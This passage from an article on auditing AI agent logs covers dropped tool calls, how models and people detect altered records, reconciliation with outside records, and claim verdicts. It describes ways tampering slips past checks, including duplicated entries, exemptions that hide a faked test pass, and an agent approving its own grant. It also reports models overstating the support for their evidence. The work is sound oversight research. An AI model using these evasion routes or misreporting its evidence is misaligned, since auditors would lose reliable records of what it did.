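A language model did this examination and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks but gave the last one, aider, partial credit. The first model had given aider no credit, and a blind human review upheld that verdict. Two people checked the first model's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33. This was just below the 80% minimum Dai and colleagues had set, so the paper draws no conclusions about those properties. The finding that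 no framework has an outside record is more secure, since two models searched for one and neither found it. It covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Claude Code, and a company can still add a gateway or collect server logs itself.

Records can have gaps without anyone tampering with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding tasks, exactly as released. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model requested 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that requested several calls at once, which SWE-agent doesn't accept. Another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained. SWE-agent reported each rejection to the model but saved neither the rejected call nor the rejection.

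The refused calls never ran, so they had no effects for the record to miss. But an auditor who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do would get the wrong answer. Across 365 unaltered records from all the hosts, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all came from SWE-agent, so the problem seems to depend heavily on the host.

### How often readers notice an altered record

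An experienced reader might hope to notice that something in a log doesn't fit. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five hosts carry out 14 coding tasks twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. They then copied 115 of the records and changed one item in each copy. They removed a message or tool result, rewrote one (for example, by turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one that never existed. Three models and a group of 20 people judged altered and unaltered records separately, with three people per record:

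| Reader | All altered records flagged | Records with an item removed flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. DeepSeek flagged records with a missing item about as often as unaltered ones, so it was almost useless for detecting omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 had a low false-alarm rate, but even so, if one record in 100 had been altered, only about one in twelve of its flags would be correct.

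Dai and colleagues made the alterations subtle on purpose, revising their script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one. It was right 57.5% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing. DeepSeek was right 61% of the time. Readers would presumably notice clumsier edits more often.

Dai and colleagues also asked two of the models more directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the runs, but this didn't solve the problem of omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models more often rejected records with an invented claim that every test had passed, with Claude Sonnet 5 rejecting all 14 and DeepSeek 11. The models could detect this claim because the record contained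 no output from such a test.

From the unaltered records, the same three models correctly identified the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. An accurate and confident summary of a log therefore does not show that the log is intact.

The models also overstated how often their evidence had independent support. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 87% of its quotations as having such support, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage found it for 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. The check was lenient because it counted tool output that the host itself had saved as support.

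### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues then had programs outside the host write a second record. A program between the host and the model saved every request and reply, and the sandbox the host ran in logged each process that started and each file that changed.

Their software splits the outside record and the host's log into items, such as one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool result. It then compares the two to find items missing from the host's log and items that appear only there, which are invented or altered. Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into items, plus exemptions for text that a host legitimately writes itself.

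This comparison found all 28 of aider's false records. The other results were:

| Test | Altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three hosts with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more hosts, tested later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Five hosts with DeepSeek V4 Pro, some exemptions added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

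The result in the first row is the most convincing, because Dai and colleagues couldn't adjust the rules to fit the records. The software raised no false alarms in 84 records, though the true rate could still be up to about 4%, by the Wilson interval used earlier. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the outside record of a different task, the software flagged every one, so the rules weren't simply too loose to raise an alarm.

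The last column counts only alarms about invented or altered items. In the first test, the software also reported items missing from 15 of the 84 unaltered records. Those reports were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped the missing calls.

The last row shows only one false alarm because Dai and colleagues added exemptions after reading some of the records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the software flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the host saves the last tool result of a run but never sends it to the model, so the record of model traffic doesn't contain it.

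The scoring script, written in advance, couldn't read one host's exported database properly and detected only three of the eight omissions there. Dai and colleagues found all eight after decoding the export, which raised the total from 47 to 52 of 56.

One of the two alterations missed in the first test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool result. An auditor may care about this result most, but can't check it by comparing model traffic. The sandbox log holds only the process's exit code, which normally shows whether a program succeeded.

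Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the matching rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed. In another 35 attempts, it copied a genuine item to a second place in the log, and all of these passed because the software checked only whether the text existed in the outside record. In a stricter version, each item in the outside record can match only one item in the log, with an exception for repeated tool results. This version caught all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from Cline.

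The tests covered 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. Dai and colleagues didn't isolate the hosts from the network in the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, but in the GPT-5.5 runs the host's only network connection went through the recording program. An ordinary laptop can connect in many other ways, and traffic sent through any of them could be missing from the second record.

### How to reconcile two logs

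Reconciliation applies the same two-way comparison to logs that different parties keep. In the invoice example, the company can compare its host's log with the ledger vendor's:

1. Get each log directly from its writer, save an untouched copy and check it against any outside checkpoint. The company shouldn't be the one that passes the vendor's log to the auditor.
2. Decide which events both logs should contain. A call that an employee refused belongs only in the host's log, and another customer's query belongs only in the vendor's.
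3. Put tool names and arguments into the same form and correct for differences between the clocks. Search a little beyond the start and end of the run.
4. Match records by their shared correlation identifier. If there is none, use the vendor's request number, or failing that the credential, arguments and time.
5. Use each record only once. Group repeated attempts at one call together, but keep every attempt visible.
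6. Compare the contents of each matched pair, including the arguments, the result and the outcome.
7. List what remains in the host's log, and separately what remains in the vendor's.
8. Look for evidence that explains each leftover record. If there is none, report the record as unexplained.

Comparing the number of queries in each log cannot replace this procedure. Even if both logs contain nine queries, the host's log may be missing a real query and contain an invented one.

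Suppose the vendor's log shows 11 requests, while the host's log shows nine queries, numbered 12 to 20. Each request carries the span identifier of the call that produced it:

| Calls in the host's log | Requests in the vendor's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Seven queries | One for each | Matched |
| Query 16 | Two with the same identifier and arguments, four seconds apart | Automatic retry |
| Query 20 | Two with the same identifier and arguments, six seconds apart | Automatic retry |

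The connection broke twice, and each time the host's network code resent the request. That code runs after the host's logging function has written its entry, so for each of these calls the host recorded one call and the vendor recorded two requests. The resent requests account for the entire difference of two, and the agent made nine queries.

Without the identifier, the auditor would know only that the vendor recorded two more requests than the host. The extra requests might be retries, calls lost from the host's log, or calls from another of the company's agents using the same credential. Matching arguments and close times would make retries likely, but a second agent could have looked up the same invoice at that moment. The auditor should then report the two requests as unexplained rather than assume they were retries.

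The host sets the identifier, so a dishonest host could pass off an unlogged query as a retry by giving it the identifier of a logged one. The auditor can catch this by comparing the arguments, since a retry of a query for INV-07 wouldn't request INV-03.

The company should test its procedure before relying on it. It can delete one entry from a copy of the log, add a false one and repeat a genuine one, then check whether the comparison finds all three changes. It can also compare a log with the vendor's records of a different run, as Dai and colleagues did. If the comparison finds no mismatch, the matching rules are too loose.

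### What two matching logs can still miss

A second log helps detect tampering only if the same person can't change both. The invoice company runs the host and the file server on the same machine, so the employee who deleted the record of reading INV-07 from the host's log might also be able to delete it from the file server's. The two logs would then match, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the deletion.

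The model provider may have a better second record, because every invoice the agent read became part of a later request to the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their first GPT-5.5 test, and each matched their own. For the two hosts they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A company that wants to rely on such copies needs to know which calls the provider stores and for how long.

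Separate owners can also collude. To hide a query, the company and the ledger vendor can each delete their entry for it and rebuild their chain. Regular checkpoints with a third party make this harder, because the two would have to agree before the next checkpoint. Checkpoints don't help if the two owners agree before the run, because then neither has to write the entry. For a payment or an email, the auditor can still check with someone outside the agreement, such as the bank or the recipient.

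Two logs can contain the same error if it occurs before either one records the data. Dai and colleagues altered a host so that it replaced the output of a failed test with a passing result before the model or the log received it. The host's log and the record of model traffic then both showed the false result. The sandbox's log of exit codes revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred and produced no false alarms in 14 normal runs. Similarly, if the file server returned the wrong text for an invoice, the host and the model provider would both record that text accurately, and only the original file would reveal the error.

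Some actions produce no record on either side. If the agent had a shell and used it to read the twelfth invoice, the file server would have no entry for it. The vendor could also answer every query correctly and then copy the company's data for its own use, and neither log would contain anything unusual. One reader raised this risk in the *halo-record* launch thread.

### What these checks cost

Hashing takes little time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' synthetic test, the complete recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain JSON log. At that rate, recording the invoice run's 21 calls would take about a millisecond. Closing an epoch and preparing its blockchain entry took around 30 milliseconds, but a company can do this in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

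At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the hashes of 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of it. Using a timestamping authority or exchanging hashes with a business partner avoids blockchain fees.

A second record needs more space because it repeats the contents of the logs. Dai and colleagues calculated that theirs had to hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. In practice it held 2.78 times as much, partly because two of the hosts rewrote their whole log file at every step and the recorder kept each version. A second record also duplicates any private data in the logs, and the company has to protect that copy too.

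The largest burden is probably the time people spend on unmatched records. At the rate of 37 false alarms in 115 records, a company with 1,000 runs a week would have to investigate about 320 false alarms a week. Exemptions reduce this work, but each one creates a place to hide a change. In one of Dai and colleagues' later tests, the software detected that someone had changed a failed test result to a pass, but an exemption for shortened tool output suppressed the alarm.

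To limit the work, the company can reconcile every email, payment and deletion but only a random sample of the remaining calls. It should choose the sample after the run, so that nobody who might alter the log knows in advance which calls an auditor will check.

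## Deciding whether the records support a claim about an agent

After reconciling the logs, an auditor knows which records match and which remain unexplained. The next step is to decide whether the records support a particular claim about the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October 2026, sets out a method for this that borrows from professional auditing, where auditors accept an engagement only if they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence they need.

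Under this method, an auditor can check a claim once somebody has specified four things:

- the policy that the agent had to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these four things, so no log could confirm or refute it. The operator and the auditor have to agree on all four before the auditor reads any records. Otherwise, an operator who finds an unapproved email could decide that the policy never applied to it.

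### The three verdicts

Many claims say that every action of some kind met a policy. The method allows three verdicts on such a claim:

- It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action it covers broke the policy. If the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- It is supported if there is evidence that the records cover every such action, and each action met the policy.
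- It is undecidable in all other cases, and the auditor names the missing record.

An undecidable claim may still be true. The verdict means only that these records can't settle it.

### One claim in five states of evidence

The paper applies the method to a hypothetical case, and nobody ran an agent for it. A firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under this policy, before the agent sends the email, a signed-in person must approve a grant from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

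The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. Even if the auditor finds it supported, the firm can't say that a person approves every external email.

Three parties write the records: the agent, the authorization server, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The paper considers five states of evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
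|---|---|---|
| A | Only the configuration: the agent may email any domain, and an approval step is switched on | March claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server's log shows a prior approval | This email met P-7 |
| C | The agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat interface, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no grant for it | March claim contradicted |
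| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the auditor can tell from the configuration what the agent was able to do, but not what it sent. In state B, the auditor has matched one email, and would have to match every other March delivery in the same way to support the claim.

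The email in state C refutes the claim, because the claim is that every email had a grant and this one did not. This holds only if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved a grant. An approval in February could cover an email in March, so the March log alone might not be enough.

The confirmation in the chat interface doesn't change the verdict, because the agent's own software wrote it and P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server. The AIMS draft also distinguishes such confirmations from grants. If P-7 accepted confirmations in the chat, the missing grant would no longer be a violation, but the auditor still couldn't support the claim, because only the agent's side would have recorded the approvals. Even when an agent's log entry names a grant, the auditor needs to check it against the server's log. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*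 (2026), a study of agent logs from a simulated bank, likewise treats a saved citation as a record of what the agent referred to, not as proof of authorization.

Even when the verdict is "contradicted", the user may have intended to send the email. The records can't show what the user understood or who is legally responsible.

In state D, a storage migration destroyed the part of the server's log that might have contained the grant. Nobody can tell whether the grant never existed or was lost with the log, so the auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This rule could benefit a firm that loses a log containing evidence against it, and the paper leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. A customer could address this by making the loss of a required log a breach of contract in itself.

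State E, the mail gateway case described earlier, is undecidable because people and the agent share an account. Records that omit who acted can also lead to false accusations. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), models wrote condensed records of agents' runs, which were checked in place of the full logs. In one customer-service test, where customers could also use tools, the condensed records often left out who had acted. This omission caused most of the false violation findings under one of the policies.

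### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logs them. In a second case, it also sends a third email without a grant and doesn't log it. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, but the logs are identical.

An auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The paper calls a decision rule sound if it never returns either of these verdicts wrongly, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable" in both cases.

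The same reasoning applies to any log from which the agent's operator could omit a violation. However many approved emails the log contains, the operator could have left out an unapproved one, so a sound rule can never return "supported" from that log alone. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't solve this problem, because an omitted email has no entry to protect. A gateway's log would help because it would include the third email.

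Similarly, if only the agent's operator records approvals, the records would look the same whether or not a person had approved anything. The problem remains if an independent server records that someone approved "an email" but omits the recipient, since the approval might have been for another message.

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, apply the same idea to deciding whether an updated agent is safe to deploy, and describe it as a standard result. They also calculate how often a rule must be wrong if it sometimes gives an answer anyway. If the rule abstains with probability *r*, it gives a definite answer with probability 1 − *r*. It can't distinguish the safe case from the harmful one, so it gives each answer equally often in both. One of the two answers must therefore have a probability of at least half the total, and that answer is wrong in one of the cases:

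highest error rate ≥ (1 − r) / 2

A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two cases.

This result is about the worst case. If the firm's agents rarely omitted an email, an auditor who trusted their logs would usually be right. But the auditor would need evidence of how often agents omit emails, which the agents' logs can't provide. Professional auditors accept some risk of error and often check only a sample, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes neither practice in its method.

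### How realistic the assumptions are

The argument depends on the assumption that the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never invent any. That isn't always true. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records kept for accountability, although the survey wasn't about logs that agents write.

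The impossibility argument still holds without this assumption. If the operator can invent entries as well as omit them, more histories fit the same log, and "supported" becomes harder to justify. The assumption matters more for "contradicted". In state C, the gateway's log shows that an email left the shared account, and the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. An operator has little reason to invent evidence against its own agent, but an employee who leaked a document might add that entry to blame the agent. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor wouldn't have to rely on the agent's log to identify the sender.

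The paper also assumes that an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the agent's operator can't change those records. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the server's log and its IT department exports the gateway's. That protects the audit from the team that runs the agent, but not from a manager in charge of all three teams. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading how independent an audit is in terms of who conducts it, what models it runs on and what evidence it uses.

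A third assumption is that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. An agent that controls the user's browser might be able to approve its own request, and the server's log would show an ordinary approval. Under P-7, grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf don't count, but the auditor might not be able to recognize one. Requiring a second device for approvals would reduce this risk.

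According to the paper, requiring a person to approve every email separately may lead people to approve requests without reading them, and an auditor can still check a grant for a batch of documents if the grant lists each document.

### Evidence from similar methods

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports no test of its method on real or simulated audits. It suggests testing the method by planting known violations, deleting some fields or records, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict. Two other studies have tested similar ideas.

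In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) asked a language model whether groups of agents had broken rules about sharing and using information. The model could answer that a violation was "supported", "ruled out" or "unknown". In 768 cases, Han had deleted the decisive records, so the right answer was "unknown". With a general prompt, the model answered "supported" or "ruled out" in 576 of them (75%). A prompt that stated each rule and the evidence it required reduced this to 53 of 533 cases (10%).

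The second figure covers only the cases in which the model gave a valid answer. With the longer prompt, it gave one for only 78% of all the material it received. This was below the minimum Han had set in advance, so Han calls the planned comparison inconclusive. The improvement carried over only partly to a system other people had built. There, the model still answered "unknown" when the decisive record was missing, but it changed its verdict in 15 of 28 cases after Han removed only irrelevant records.

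Han's work suggests a simple check on any auditor, human or machine. A company can delete records from copies of a log and see how the auditor's verdicts change. Removing records may turn "supported" or "contradicted" into "undecidable", but it should never turn one of those two verdicts into the other.

In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a program that judges claims about agent evaluations as pass, invalid or inconclusive. On 1,392 records of simulated sales, the program agreed with an earlier manual audit on all five points the audit had labelled. Five is a small number, and Zhu and Chang acknowledge that much cruder rules could have matched all five labels.

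In a separate test, Zhu and Chang committed to a list of 30 sales before running any. When they withheld the final record of one sale, the program found the gap and returned an inconclusive verdict on coverage. A list made in advance lets an auditor see that a record is missing. But Zhu and Chang, who work for an AI company, controlled every role in the test, including the one that issued the list.

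### The five dimensions of *Auditable Agents*

The method extends the earlier framework by Nian and colleagues, who share several authors with it. Their framework has five dimensions, each of which an auditor needs to judge a single action:

| Dimension | What the auditor must be able to establish | Example from the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Which invoice numbers each query contained |
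| Lifecycle coverage | What came before and after | Whether a call was a retry, and whether anyone refused an earlier one |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action met the policy | Whether the email required an approval and had one |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Which employee started the run |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone changed the record | Whether the hashes match an outside checkpoint |

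Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability with two numbers. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions. Suppose each call in the invoice run needs three fields (the tool, the arguments and the result), and the log has all three for the file reads and the email but only the tool's name for the nine queries:

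coverage = 21 / 21 = 100%

fidelity = (12 × 1 + 9 × 1/3) / 21 = 71%

Both numbers look good, but Nian and colleagues point out that one missing field can make a whole class of policies undecidable, however many events the log contains. An auditor therefore has to start with the claim and identify the fields it requires.

Their own evidence comes from three separate studies. A program that scans source code reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. The findings concern security, so they are only indirect evidence about logging, and some may be false alarms. When Nian and colleagues scanned the assistant OpenClaw with a newer version of the program, its automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probably false.

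In the second study, a program that checks tool calls before they run blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the time to write a signed record. That is about 0.17 seconds over the 21 calls in the invoice run. This is good evidence that detailed logging does not have to slow an agent down much.

In the third study, researchers tried to identify which of several agents had written each part of a text after the logs were gone. They hid statistical signals in the agents' word choices and attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When they removed all the agents' names, they scored only 22% to 24% on a separate measure of attribution. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the separate measure may be stricter than the share of correct guesses, since competing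 methods scored at most about 4% on it.

The same research group built all three tools, and it hasn't used them to do a complete audit of one system. It also gives no guidance on how high a score has to be. Its most practical result may be the Auditability Card, a list of six questions for developers. Five are about the dimensions, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing.

### A worksheet for the 12 invoices

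Before the company can test the claim that "the agent checked all 12 invoices", it has to decide what "checked" means. If it only means "opened", the file server's log is enough to show whether the claim is true. If it means "compared correctly with the ledger", a log of tool calls can't fully show this, because the comparison takes place inside the model. A useful definition between the two is that, before sending the email, the agent received the full text of each invoice and the ledger's result for that invoice's number.

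The worksheet below follows the one in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The policy and its version are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "The agent checked all 12 invoices." |
| Policy and version | Invoice rule, version 1: the agent must receive each invoice's full text and the ledger's answer for its number before it emails the result. "No entry found" counts as an answer, but an error doesn't. |
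| Actions and period | The 12 files named in the prompt of run-0417, from the first prompt on 21 September 2026 until the email |
| Records and writers | Prompt and call log (the company's host); file log with the number of lines returned (the company's file server); query log with arguments and answers (the ledger vendor, which sends it directly to the auditor) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the records show both items for all 12 invoices. Contradicted if a complete record shows that the agent didn't receive one of them. Otherwise undecidable. |
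| Result | Contradicted: the vendor's complete log contains no query or answer that covers the twelfth invoice |
| Gaps and next steps | Have the agent list both amounts for every invoice, and have software compare them with the logs. Stop the email if an invoice is missing from the list. |
| Out of reach | Whether the model actually compared the amounts, and why it skipped the twelfth invoice |

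The vendor's log is the best record for this verdict because the company can't change it. Another of the company's agents might share the same credential, but that doesn't affect the verdict, since no query made with that credential was for the twelfth invoice. The auditor should read the server's responses as well as the query arguments, in case a query about another invoice also returned the twelfth. The verdict also depends on the ledger being available only through this vendor's server, since otherwise the agent could have looked up the invoice elsewhere.

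If the vendor had lost its log, the file server's log could still contradict the claim, as long as it was complete and the prompt contained no invoice text. An outside auditor might trust this log less than the vendor's, because the company runs both the file server and the host. If both logs were lost, the host's log would still show 11 file reads, but the host might have omitted the twelfth, so the records could not settle the claim.

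The invoice claim covers a fixed list, so the auditor needs evidence for each of the 12 invoices but doesn't have to prove that the log contains every other call. The email claim is different because a hidden email could always make it false. For the invoice claim, an invented entry is a greater danger than a missing one. If the host falsely recorded a read and a query for the twelfth invoice, its log would appear to support the claim, and the auditor would have to compare it with the file server's and the vendor's records to find the error.
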